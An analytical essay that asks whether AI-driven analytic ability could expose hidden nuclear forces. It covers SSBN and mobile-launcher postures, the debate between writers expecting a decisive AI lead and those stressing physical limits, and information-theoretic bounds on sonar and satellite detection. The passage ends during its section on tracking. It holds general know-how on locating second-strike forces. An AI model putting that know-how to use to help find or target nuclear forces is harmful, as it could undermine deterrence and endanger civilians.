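# Can greater intelligence substitute for sensors, platforms and weapons against nuclear forces?

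## Hidden nuclear forces and how they are found

A second-strike force is the part of a country's nuclear arsenal that can survive an attack and retaliate. Deterrence between nuclear powers depends on it, because a government that expects retaliation has little to gain from striking first. These forces consist mainly of submarines and missile-carrying trucks, which survive chiefly because an enemy does not know where they are. Writers on advanced AI disagree over whether a large enough advantage in intelligence could expose them, or whether an attacker would still be limited by its sensors, vehicles and weapons.

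Naval officers use "intelligence" to mean information that comes from spying, intercepted messages or broken codes. Computer scientists use it to mean the capacity to reason, model, infer and plan. From here on, *secret intelligence* means the first and *analytic ability* means the second, whether in people or machines. The difference matters because mediocre analysts can find a submarine if their navy has stolen the enemy's patrol orders, while a brilliant analyst without data cannot. *Hardware* means sensors, weapons and the platforms that carry them, such as satellites, aircraft, ships and drones.

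### Silos, launchers and submarines

A silo is a hardened underground tube that holds one missile. It cannot move, and digging it takes months of work in plain view. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), part of a long-running public estimate called the Nuclear Notebook, describes three silo fields that China has been building in its northern deserts since 2020. Yumen has 120 silos, Hami 110 and Yulin 90, with about three kilometers between neighboring silos. Outside researchers found and counted them on commercial satellite images. It is harder to tell whether the silos are full. The US Defense Department thinks China has loaded more than 100, but the Notebook's team saw no widespread loading in images from several companies. Silo missiles survive because the silos are hardened, because there are many of them, or because their owner fires them before the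 attacking warheads land. They do not rely on hiding, so they are not considered further here.

A mobile launcher is a heavy vehicle that carries a ballistic missile, raises it upright and fires it. Its home base is usually as easy to find as a silo. Kristensen and colleagues counted garages to estimate that China has about 28 launchers for the DF-41, its newest established mobile long-range missile. Launchers are harder to find once they leave their bases. China can put them in tunnels across large mountain areas, and Kristensen and colleagues judge that no attacker could catch them all, though they give no calculation. Russia has deployed a laser called Peresvet with at least five of its mobile missile divisions. Its official purpose is to cover their maneuvers, which Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, think may mean blinding spy satellites.

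An SSBN is a nuclear-powered submarine that can launch nuclear-armed ballistic missiles from under water. It too is hidden only part of the time. Satellite images from March 8, 2026 showed all six of China's SSBNs, four at the Longpo base on Hainan Island and two at a shipyard on the Bohai Sea. A surprise attack might find a force this exposed, but Kristensen and colleagues think a nuclear attack on China would more likely follow a period of rising tension, which would give its forces time to prepare.

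The table lists the main long-range forces of the three largest nuclear powers. The Russian figures come from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), which publishes the Notebook. The American figures come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. An ICBM is a ballistic missile that can travel between continents.

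| Country | SSBNs | Mobile ICBM launchers | ICBMs in silos |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | none | 400 |
| Russia | 13 | 198 | 126 |
| China | 6 | 132, plus an unknown number for the new DF-61 | 343 silos, many perhaps empty |

Britain has four nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarines and India has three, while France runs its fleet from Île Longue on the Atlantic coast. China has about 300 mobile launchers for the DF-26 missile, which has a range of about 4,000 kilometers. The table of Chinese forces in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) is based on the assumption that roughly a third of these launchers have a nuclear mission.

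Not every submarine is available at once. Kristensen and Korda assume that two American boats are in long-term maintenance at any time, and the Notebook makes the same allowance for Russia. An American SSBN has room for 20 missiles, each with four or five warheads on average, so an attacker who misses one loaded boat misses 80 warheads or more. A Chinese SSBN carries 12 missiles, with one warhead each in the Notebook's count.

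### From search to confirmation

To eliminate a hidden force, an attacker must complete seven steps against each submarine or launcher: search, detect, identify, track, reach, destroy and confirm. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) divides the hunt for submarines in much the same way up to tracking, but leaves out weapons because nobody can use one without a target. Every step uses both hardware and analysis, in proportions that vary greatly from step to step.

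**Search** means moving a sensor of limited range over an area that contains the target at an unknown location. Hardware determines the number of sensors, their range and the speed of their platforms, while analysis determines where to send them first.

On land, the main search tool is the imaging satellite. A satellite in low orbit passes over a place within minutes, so searching depends heavily on the revisit time, the interval between two images of the same spot. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) trace how fast this interval has fallen. Two French SPOT satellites of the late 1980s and early 1990s could photograph a given target once a day at a resolution of ten meters. The company Planet has 21 SkySat satellites that can photograph a target six times a day at half a meter, and it plans for up to thirty times a day. A truck averaging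 40 kilometers an hour can travel 160 kilometers between images at the present rate and 32 at the planned one.

Those rates apply to places already chosen for photographing. Planet's 150 or so smaller Dove satellites cover the whole Earth, but only once a day and at four meters per pixel, so a 20-meter launcher would be about five pixels long. Cameras also need daylight and a clear sky. Radar satellites can work at night and through cloud because they send down their own microwave pulses and record the echoes. The usual design, synthetic aperture radar, combines echoes from many points along the orbit to get the sharpness of an antenna far longer than any satellite could carry.

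Detection depends on a signature, any physical trace that gives an object away. A submarine's signatures include its wake, its heat and a slight distortion of the Earth's magnetic field, but sound is the most important because it travels far through water. Passive sonar listens with an array of underwater microphones. It emits nothing that could warn the submarine's crew, but it gives only the direction of a noise, so the hunter has to maneuver to work out the distance. Active sonar sends out a pulse and picks up the echo. This works against a silent target, but the submarine can generally detect the pulse from much farther away than the sender can use the echo, so its crew has a chance to steer clear. Stefanick reports that passive detection ranges seem to be shrinking as submarines get quieter. Nuclear submarines occasionally even collide, as the British *Vanguard* and the French *Le Triomphant*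 did in the Atlantic in 2009.

The hardware at this step is the sensors, including their size, number and placement. The analysis is deciding whether each piece of data contains a target or only noise. It can miss a target or raise a false alarm, which is a report of a target where there is none. With the same data, a more sensitive setting gives fewer misses but more false alarms. False alarms add up quickly over a large area because the system makes thousands or millions of these decisions an hour, by Stefanick's estimate. A system that made a million decisions an hour and raised a false alarm in one of every 100,000 would produce ten false alarms an hour, or 240 a day, while searching for perhaps a handful of real submarines. Each false alarm requires an aircraft sortie or some other closer look, unless better analysis can rule it out.

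**Identification** depends on analysis more than any other step does. A shape on a road may be a launcher, a fuel truck or a decoy, and a sound in the sea may come from an SSBN, an attack submarine (one built to hunt ships and other submarines) or a device that imitates them. Identification still requires adequate sensors, because analysis cannot recover a detail that the sensor did not record. Some details are not visible from the outside. Some analysts believe that Chinese crews can switch a DF-26 between conventional and nuclear warheads, possibly even after loading the missile on its vehicle, so a perfect photograph of the launcher might not show which kind it carried.

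**Tracking** means knowing where the target is until a weapon arrives. Analysis can bridge short gaps by predicting where a vehicle or boat will go next. Longer gaps require more sensors or a platform that follows the target. At sea that platform is usually an attack submarine, which is scarce. By Stefanick's count, the United States had 96 attack submarines in 1985 and 50 at the end of fiscal year 2022. They are spread over two oceans and needed for many other jobs. Russia and China together have 19 SSBNs.

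**Reaching** the target depends mostly on hardware. It takes enough weapons with sufficient range and speed, near enough to the right place. The locations of China's new silo fields are public, but according to Kristensen and colleagues, the fields are beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles. A long-range nuclear missile can reach them, but its flight takes about half an hour. In that time, a truck traveling at 40 kilometers an hour could drive 20 kilometers. Good planning can shorten the delay before launch, and a forecast of the truck's route can move the aim point, but neither shortens the missile's flight time.

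**Destruction** requires a weapon powerful and accurate enough for the target. More warheads can make up for knowing less about the target's location, and vice versa. If an attacker knows only that a launcher is somewhere inside a circle, it can cover the whole circle with warheads. Halving the radius cuts the number needed to a quarter, because the area shrinks with the square of the radius. Even if the attacker knows the exact location, it still needs at least one warhead per target, so better knowledge cannot help once it has no warheads left.

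Discussions of attacks on hidden nuclear forces most often skip the step of confirming a kill. The attacker needs a working sensor at the scene after the strike, and must then judge whether the wreck was a launcher or a decoy. Large underwater explosions fill the sea with noise that makes it harder for passive sonar to detect submarines. An attacker that cannot confirm a kill must either fire again or accept that the target may have survived.

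If each of the seven steps in the chain succeeds 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of completing all seven against one submarine is about 70 percent, and the chance of doing so against all of five submarines is about 17 percent. For a 90 percent chance against all five, each step would have to succeed about 99.7 percent of the time. Real steps are not independent. A broken code or a new kind of sensor would raise the odds of success at several steps, while jamming or a storm would lower them at several. But the chance of completing the chain still can't exceed the chance of completing its weakest step. If six steps are perfect and one works half the time, the attacker has a 50 percent chance against one submarine and, if the failures are independent, about a 3 percent chance against all five.

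### Open ocean and defended waters

SSBN fleets break this chain at different stages. American boats are very quiet, sail mostly without escorts, and have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometers of open ocean. According to Stefanick, they are safe largely because searching for and detecting them is impractical, so the US Navy does not have to guard them against the later stages of the chain.

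Russia and China cannot count on that. Their submarines have been easier to detect, and their bases lie near the territory of American allies, so other navies can watch the boats leave. Both countries therefore keep their SSBNs in defended waters close to home, called bastions. Russia's are probably in the Barents and Kara Seas north of Europe, and in the Sea of Okhotsk and nearby waters around Kamchatka in the Pacific. China's are thought to be in the South China Sea and the Yellow Sea, and perhaps also in parts of the East China Sea and the very shallow Bohai. A bastion is a far smaller area to search than an ocean, but the defender can fill it with attack submarines, surface ships, aircraft, mines and fixed seabed sensors, all protected by air defenses on land.

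One drawback of this arrangement is that ships and aircraft guarding SSBNs are unavailable for other missions. For China, another is range. Its newest submarine-launched missile, the JL-3, cannot hit the continental United States from the South China Sea. Kristensen and colleagues expect that a submarine would have to go far north, likely to the Bohai, to threaten even the northwestern states.

China's need for bastions depends on how loud its submarines are, and the public evidence on that is poor. Kristensen and colleagues repeat an estimate that the first boats of the present class, the Type 094, were about a hundred times louder than the quietest American or Russian SSBNs, but the estimate goes back to a 2016 blog post. Stefanick cites a Chinese source that rates them about as loud as the American *Los Angeles* class of attack submarine. Stefanick also cites a retired US Navy intelligence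 officer who told Congress in 2018 that the boats were not loud enough for the United States to be sure of finding them in a crisis. Even if the loudest estimate is right, an adversary that knew exactly where a Chinese SSBN was would still need a submarine or an aircraft that could enter the bastion and survive long enough to act on that knowledge.

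## The two positions and what "substitute" means

The idea that AI could find hidden nuclear forces predates today's chatbots. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a paper on autonomous weapons and AI, considered the idea for mobile missiles and found that a key hurdle was finding and tracking all of a country's launchers, not just one, fast enough to plan a strike around the results. More recent writers start from superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best human experts at nearly all mental work. Some hold the *intelligence-is-decisive view*, that a large enough lead in analytic ability would expose hidden nuclear forces. Critics hold the *physical-bottleneck view*, that sensors, weapons and physics limit what any level of analytic ability can achieve.

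### The case for a decisive lead

The current claim goes back to *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), an essay by a former OpenAI employee. Aschenbrenner's argument has four premises. A country with superintelligence would have the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers, each smarter than any human. They would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. Robots would take over physical labor as well, so factories could multiply and produce the new weapons in huge numbers. And a lead of a couple of years, or perhaps only months, would be enough to keep rivals from catching up in time.

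Aschenbrenner concludes that the leader in AI could probably destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they were used. In his one sentence on submarines, he writes that "improved sensor networks and analysis could locate even the quietest current nuclear submarines," and he adds in a parenthesis that the same applies to mobile launchers. He also suggests that millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip into enemy territory to find and sabotage weapons, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that escaped.

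The main evidence is an analogy with the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. But nearly all the coalition advantages Aschenbrenner lists are equipment, such as guided munitions, stealth aircraft, better sensors and better tank sights. The war is therefore evidence that much better hardware wins battles, but little evidence about what better thinking could achieve with the same hardware. The coalition could also win without destroying every tank, whereas one missed SSBN could destroy dozens of cities. Aschenbrenner admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow things down, but thinks a decisive advantage would not require anything godlike.

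Other writers have repeated the claim without adding a mechanism. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns of a "transparent ocean" and suggests that AI might pinpoint every mobile launcher. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say AI may make missiles and submarines much easier to locate.

The most detailed version is Pimpale's (2026) essay *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, in the online magazine AI Frontiers. Pimpale assumes AI that can do most engineering and office work by the mid-2030s, not superintelligence. The central premise is that a disarming strike has always been too expensive rather than physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building defenses must spend ten times as much as the side building missiles. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000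 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the side building defenses would have the advantage. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold, and applies the same reasoning to the satellites and underwater drones that would hunt for submarines.

To support this, Pimpale breaks down the spending of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent, administration and sales take 21 to 22 percent, and making and delivering the product takes 31 to 51 percent. If AI did all the research and administration for free but production costs stayed the same, total costs would fall only to between a third and a half of what they are now. A tenfold cut would also require production costs to fall by about two-thirds at one company and four-fifths at the other. Pimpale's partial answer is that production includes plenty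 of desk work and that the price of parts includes their makers' own research. For example, a star tracker, which a satellite uses to determine which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 even though its materials may cost only a few thousand.

In a longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale is more cautious about submarines. No single technology would reveal them, and they would probably keep their present advantage if only sonar processing improved. An attacker would need to combine better processing with radar satellites, laser satellites, other new sensors and large fleets of underwater drones. Pimpale thinks AI might make this practical within two to four years, if it can speed up manufacturing as well as design. Manufacturing is the largest uncertainty in the estimate, because much of what factory workers know has never been written down, which makes it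 hard to train an AI on.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay published on Substack, also assumes a huge technological lead but reaches a more mixed conclusion. The attacker could find submarines by mapping their wakes from satellites or by flooding the oceans with autonomous sensors. But it would still have to destroy everything at once, using a limited stock of warheads on large patches of sea, while the defender cheaply added decoys and camouflage. The essay therefore considers it unlikely that finding and destroying weapons alone would defeat deterrence, but plausible that combining this with missile defense would. It judges that the United States probably could not defeat China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces. Russia would be more vulnerable in the long run, mainly because of economic decline, and smaller nuclear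 powers would be easier targets.

### The case for physical limits

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, made the opposing case in *Foreign Affairs*. They expanded on it in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit with a podcast.

They argue that submarines are hard to find because the ocean is vast and seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals. Seawater also distorts the sound that navies rely on instead, and shipping is making the sea noisier. Detecting submarines in even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of underwater drones, most of which cannot stay out for long or communicate secretly over long distances. Some of the sensors would have to go into contested waters, where the defender could sabotage them.

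The defender would also respond in other ways. A navy can play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. An army can hang nets over roads, build fake launchers, drive the real ones faster or, in a crisis, shoot down satellites. Most of these measures do not require advanced AI. Finally, the attacker has to find all its targets at about the same time, and can't rehearse fully to check that its system works.

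The limits on sound and radar come from physics, so they hold even if the defender does nothing. Nets and decoys deceive the attacker, and could work even against one with plenty of sensors, but the defender must know roughly what it faces and have time to react. The political scientist James Fearon makes an argument of this second kind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) summarizes him as arguing that countermeasures could thwart a disarming strike in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Edward Geist of the research organization RAND goes further and argues that AI may do more to improve deception than to help attackers see through it.

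Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede several points, especially on mobile launchers. Winter-Levy says the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can digest. AI trained on pictures of the launchers could search this material and might shrink the area to search and bomb by orders of magnitude. Both also accept that very rapid progress in AI could give an attacker an advantage until its rivals adapted. Winter-Levy does not fully endorse another of Geist's arguments, that some of these problems may be too hard to compute even for extremely advanced AI.

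Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, reply directly to Aschenbrenner. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most mental work.) They point out that nuclear weapons are old, simple technology, spread across silos, bombers and submarines, and that the weapons are not on a network, so attackers can't hack them directly. Better sensors may help an attacker, but physics limits how much usable information, such as engine noise, gets through churning seawater. Still, they "remain unsure" whether Aschenbrenner is wrong. They think the most common mistake in discussions of AI is to underrate it, and the second most common is to assume it can do anything. They say the question needs far more sophisticated analysis than their own.

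None of these writers calculates the chance of finding a whole fleet. Pimpale, whose study is the most technically detailed, calls it qualitative because much of the necessary information is secret. Stefanick, whom both Pimpale and Winter-Levy cite, expects SSBNs to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Pimpale accepts that this may be right in general but thinks it may not hold if one side gets many years ahead of the other in technology. So Pimpale and Winter-Levy agree that submarines are very hard to find with present equipment, and disagree mostly about how quickly an attacker could get better equipment and how well the defender could respond.

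### Measuring substitution

Economists have a standard way to describe how well one input can replace another, called the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function. Let A be analytic ability, H hardware and Y the output, for example the area a navy can search properly in a day. If the two inputs have equal weight, the function is

Y = (½A^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily a user can swap one input for the other. If analysis becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to hardware, a navy that wants the same output at the lowest cost will raise its ratio of analysis to hardware by about 2 percent when σ is 2, but only about half a percent when σ is 0.5.

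Suppose both inputs start at 1, so output is also 1, and analytic ability (A) then increases while the hardware stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the function simplifies to Y = 2A/(A + 1), which approaches 2 but never reaches it. With an elasticity of 2, ρ is ½ and Y = ((√A + 1)/2)², which has no upper limit. The middle column shows the borderline case, an elasticity of 1, in which Y = √A.

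| Analytic ability | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 1.9998 | 100 | 2,550 |
| Unlimited | 2 | No limit | No limit |

With the lower elasticity, unlimited analytic ability would only double a navy's output. With the higher one, a hundredfold improvement in ability would raise output about thirtyfold. The two sides could agree on how capable AI will become and still disagree about submarines, because they assume different elasticities.

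The low case naturally describes work done in sequence. Suppose a research team spends half its time thinking and half running experiments. If AI made the thinking a hundred times faster, the project would take 50.5 percent of the original time, so the team would work 1.98 times as fast, as in the table. However capable the AI is, the people running the experiments eventually can't go any faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Pimpale applies it to weapons research.

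The high case can't hold when there is no hardware. With an elasticity of 2, a navy with a hundred times the analytic ability but no hardware would have an output of 25, even though a search needs at least one sensor. But analysis can replace hardware over a limited range. If a satellite fleet took ten times as many pictures as analysts had time to examine, software that examined them all would do as much good as ten times the satellites. Once the software had caught up, only more or better pictures would help. Winter-Levy's concession about mobile launchers concerns this kind of backlog. The argument about seawater is that much of the useful information about submarines never reaches a sensor.

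The elasticity can therefore differ at each step from search to confirmation. It is probably high for telling a launcher from a fuel truck in a sharp photograph, and close to zero for a missile's half-hour flight. The function serves only to state the disagreement precisely, because nobody has measured these elasticities and analytic ability has no natural unit.

### Direct and indirect substitution

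*Direct substitution* means using greater analytic ability to get more from existing sensors and weapons. In the function, A rises and H stays the same. *Indirect substitution* means using that ability to invent better sensors and weapons, which must then be built and deployed, so H rises too. With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the hardware doubles the ceiling from 2 to 4. Low direct substitution therefore does not rule out a decisive advantage, but the attacker would have to build the hardware to achieve it.

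Most of the case for a decisive lead depends on indirect substitution. Aschenbrenner assumes new sensor networks, drones and robot factories; Pimpale assumes satellites and underwater drones; and *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* assumes wake-mapping technology or oceans full of sensors. Aschenbrenner also suggests that the first superintelligent systems might be decisive even before they are widely deployed, partly by hacking an enemy's forces, but he does not explain how hacking would find a submarine at sea.

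Direct substitution can happen much faster than indirect substitution and is easier to hide. Winter-Levy points out that rivals might not notice if the United States suddenly got much better at interpreting data it already collected, but they would see it filling the ocean with sensors. Indirect substitution also requires what Rendall and colleagues call procurement and production. Pimpale expects new satellites to take at least a year or two even with advanced AI, and thinks the biggest risk to the attacker is that the defender will see them and react. The attacker could try to avoid this by secretly adding radar to a future generation of Starlink internet satellites, though Pimpale doubts that it would stay secret.

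Pimpale also argues that the defender would be too slow, since a new class of submarine would take at least five to seven years. That is a good reason to doubt that the defender could redesign its fleet in time, but it does not apply to tunnels and decoys for mobile launchers, which Pimpale agrees a defender could build fairly quickly.

Analytic ability could help an attacker in five main ways. One is to extract more from data, for instance by combining faint sonar, magnetic and radar readings that reveal nothing separately. Another is to predict behavior, such as where a launcher crew will drive next, which works only if the crew has habits to learn. A third is to discover new signatures. This is direct substitution if existing sensors record the signature, and indirect if detecting it requires a new instrument. Pimpale is optimistic about detecting wakes and heat, because progress there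 depends mostly on signal processing and a better understanding of the ocean.

An attacker could also obtain secrets, for example by breaking into the systems a navy uses to track and communicate with its own submarines. The attacker could then get the submarines' locations from the navy's records instead of having to detect them through seawater. Finally, an attacker could use its existing forces better, above all by choosing when to strike. Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible, since Russian and Chinese mobile launchers would be in their garrisons and only a few submarines would be at sea. That advantage would shrink if the defender had time to disperse its forces, as Kristensen and colleagues expect China would.

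## Statistical theory on what analysis can extract from fixed data

Direct substitution, which means using better analysis to get more from existing sensors, has a limit. Statisticians and engineers have worked out parts of this limit exactly, mostly while designing radios, radars and sonars. It depends on how much information the measurements contain about the target, so it is the same for a human sonar operator and a superintelligence. It is harder to determine how far below the limit today's navies operate.

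### Counting information in bits

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so each bit halves the number of possibilities. Suppose a navy divides an ocean into 100,000 cells and a submarine is equally likely to be in any of them. Identifying the right cell takes log₂ 100,000 bits, or about 16.6. The *mutual information* between the submarine's location V and the navy's measurements Y, written I(V; Y), is the average number of bits by which the measurements reduce uncertainty about the location.

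An analyst turns the measurements into an estimate of the location, V̂. If the analyst has no other source of information about the submarine, then

I(V; V̂) ≤ I(V; Y).

This is the data-processing inequality. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) uses it as the starting point for proofs that some tasks are impossible. No computation on the measurements can add information about the submarine that the measurements lack. The analyst computed the estimate from the measurements, so someone who already has the measurements learns nothing more about the submarine from the estimate. The measurements and the estimate together therefore carry I(V; Y) bits, and the estimate alone can't carry more than that.

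This rule also applies to AI software that sharpens photographs. The software can turn a five-pixel blur into a crisp picture of a missile launcher, but the added detail comes from the launchers in its training pictures, not from the vehicle on the road. If the five pixels fit a launcher and a fuel truck equally well, the crisp picture does not help tell them apart.

Fano's inequality converts bits into mistakes. If there are M equally likely cells and the measurements supply I bits, then

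P(wrong cell) ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M.

With 100,000 cells and 5 bits, the right-hand side is 1 − 6/16.6, so the best possible analyst names the wrong cell at least 64 percent of the time. Cutting the error rate to 10 percent would take at least 14 bits.

The real error can be much higher than this minimum. One sensor might always narrow the location to 1/32 of the ocean. This provides 5 bits of information but leaves 3,125 equally likely cells, so the analyst would be wrong 99.97 percent of the time. Another sensor might reveal the exact cell 30 percent of the time and nothing otherwise. This also provides 5 bits on average, but the analyst would be wrong 70 percent of the time.

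An attacker may not need to know the exact cell. Scarlett and Cevher give a version of the inequality for near misses that divides M by the number of cells that count as a hit. The table shows the results for an attacker who can cover 100 or 1,000 cells at once, with weapons or a closer search. "None" means the inequality sets no minimum.

| Bits from the sensors | Minimum error, one cell | Minimum error, 100 cells | Minimum error, 1,000 cells |
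|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 70% | 55% |
| 5 | 64% | 40% | 10% |
| 10 | 34% | none | none |
| 14 | 10% | none | none |

Knowledge of the crew's habits has the same effect in the formula. If analysts could rule out 99 percent of the ocean before the sensors recorded anything, M would fall to 1,000, and with 5 bits from the sensors the minimum error for a single cell would again be 40 percent. In this example, using reasoning to shrink the search area a hundredfold lowers the minimum error as much as expanding the area the weapons can cover a hundredfold. The reasoning still needs evidence, such as records of earlier patrols.

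More measurements supply more information, but Scarlett and Cevher show that if the errors in the measurements are independent, the total can't exceed the sum of what each one supplies. If each measurement supplies at most a tenth of a bit, 14 bits require at least 140 measurements. Choosing each measurement in light of earlier ones can make each more useful, but it can't raise the total above that sum. This limit constrains short-range sensors most, because even a perfect measurement of a single cell supplies only about 0.0002 bits at the start of a search, when the cell almost certainly doesn't contain the target.

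The condition about independent errors matters for Pimpale's suggestion that AI could combine faint sonar, magnetic and radar readings that reveal nothing separately. If each reading contained no information at all and the errors were independent, combining them would yield none. The idea can work if each reading contains a little information, too little to raise an alarm by itself, or if the readings share the same noise. Suppose one hydrophone picks up a submarine and a passing freighter, and another picks up only the freighter. An analyst could subtract one recording from the other and find a submarine that neither recording would reveal alone.

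### The best possible detector

In practice a detection system goes through the cells one by one and decides whether each contains a target. Let x be the data from one cell. The *likelihood ratio* is

L(x) = p(x | target) / p(x | noise only),

which is how probable such data would be with a target there, divided by how probable they would be without one. In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that the best rule is to report a target whenever this ratio exceeds a threshold. Any other rule with the same false-alarm rate misses at least as many targets. Better analysis can bring a detector closer to the true likelihood ratio, but nothing that uses the same data can outperform it.

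When hunters know the exact shape of the signal, as they roughly do with the echo of their own sonar pulse, the likelihood ratio reduces to a *matched filter*, which multiplies the recording at each moment by a copy of the expected echo and adds up the products. The echo builds up in the sum, while the noise mostly cancels out. In steady random noise, performance depends only on d, the filter's output from an echo divided by the typical size of its output from noise. The chance of detection is Φ(d − z), where z is the threshold and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the area under the bell curve up to a given point.

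Suppose five submarines are hiding in the 100,000 cells, and a detector has a 90 percent chance of detecting each one and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. On average, a scan of the ocean produces 4.5 true contacts and about 100 false ones, so only about one contact in 23 is a submarine. A matched filter needs a d of about 4.4 to perform this well. The table shows what happens when the operator changes the threshold and when the echo is half as strong.

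| False contacts per scan | Submarines found, original echo | Submarines found, half the echo |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.1 |

Each row shows the best result any analyst could achieve with that number of false contacts. To find 4.5 submarines with the weaker echo, the operator would have to accept about 18,000 false contacts per scan or collect about four times as much data. Passive sonar needs an even larger increase in data, because the hunter usually doesn't know the exact waveform of a submarine's machinery and propeller noise. The detector then has to look for a slight excess of power, and making up for a sound half as strong takes about sixteen times as much data.

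According to Stefanick, the main ways to reduce the effect of noise are to have the sensor cover a smaller region in each glimpse and to collect data for longer. Covering a smaller region requires a longer array, which needs a longer vehicle to carry it or, if a ship tows it, more careful maneuvering. Collecting data for longer may be impractical when the situation is changing quickly. The ocean also scrambles sound as it travels, which reduces the gain from both methods.

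A second look can remove many false contacts with little extra searching. If the system rechecks only the 105 or so contacts from the first scan, with the same detector and independent errors, about four submarines and 0.1 false contacts remain on average. But the errors may not be independent, because a wreck or a decoy can cause the same false alarm twice. A submarine may also have left its cell before the second look.

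### Too few independent samples

Computing the likelihood ratio requires knowing the statistics of the noise, which change constantly at sea. At low frequencies, most of the noise comes from ships. *Detectability of Low-Level Broad-Band Signals Using Adaptive MFP with Vertical Aperture Arrays* (Booth et al., 2000) describes the signal of most interest as several orders of magnitude quieter than the ships that interfere with it. Sonar engineers therefore use *adaptive beamforming*, which combines the signals from an array's hydrophones so that the array is sensitive in the direction of interest and has nulls, or directions of almost no sensitivity, toward the loud ships.

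To place the nulls, the computer has to estimate how the noise at each hydrophone correlates with the noise at every other. It does this from snapshots, which are simultaneous readings from the whole array. With N sensors and K independent snapshots, the standard method achieves on average a fraction

(K + 2 − N) / (K + 1)

of the best possible ratio of signal to noise, provided that K is at least N and the noise follows a normal distribution. For 50 hydrophones, 50 snapshots give 4 percent of the best ratio, 100 give about half and 500 give 90 percent. Mukwayi, van Wyk and McDonald (2026), in *Closed-Form Subspace Loss and Snapshot-Limited Dimension Selection for Beamspace MVDR Radar*, use this formula for radar. It gives a rule of thumb that the method needs about twice as many snapshots as sensors to come within 3 decibels of the optimum, which is a factor of two in power.

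At sea there may not be time to collect the snapshots. In *Passive sonar limits upon nulling multiple moving ships with large aperture arrays*, Baggeroer and Cox (1999) point out that a large array divides the ocean into small resolution cells, which moving ships cross quickly. A line of 50 hydrophones tuned to 60 hertz, with the usual spacing of half a wavelength, is about 600 meters long, and its sharpest beam is a little over two degrees wide. A freighter passing at 15 knots, five kilometers away, crosses that beam in about 26 seconds. If the array takes one snapshot a second, the freighter crosses almost four beams in the time needed to collect 100 snapshots.

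More hardware makes this particular problem worse. Doubling the length of the array to 100 hydrophones doubles the number of snapshots required and halves the time the freighter spends in each beam. The array then needs about 15 times the time available, up from four times. A faster computer doesn't help, because the missing data is sound that hasn't yet reached the hydrophones. Taking snapshots more often doesn't help much, because readings too close together are not independent.

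One partial remedy is diagonal loading, which adds a constant to part of the noise estimate so that chance patterns affect the result less. Another is null broadening, the subject of *Null broadening with snapshot-deficient covariance matrices in passive sonar* (Song, Kuperman and colleagues, 2003). A moving ship can stay inside a wider null for longer.

A third remedy is to solve a smaller problem. Mukwayi and colleagues simulated a radar with 1,024 antenna elements, which would need about 2,000 snapshots. When they combined the elements into 25 beams around the direction of interest, it needed only about 50, and the simplification itself reduced performance by less than 0.7 decibels. With only nine beams and three badly placed jammers, however, the loss was about 14 decibels at the highest jamming power. Their rule for choosing the number of beams requires knowing either the jammers' locations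 and power or the true noise pattern.

The sample shortage is therefore a less strict limit than the data-processing inequality. The formula describes a method that learns about the noise only from the recording. An analyst who already knows something about the noise can manage with fewer samples.

### Tracking among false alarms

A tracking program links contacts over time. It predicts where the submarine will be at the next scan, draws a region around that point called a gate, and looks for a contact inside. The more uncertain the prediction, the larger the gate. If the gate contains several contacts, any of them could be the submarine, so the next prediction is more uncertain and the next gate is larger. A larger gate takes in more false contacts, so the uncertainty can keep growing until the track is useless.

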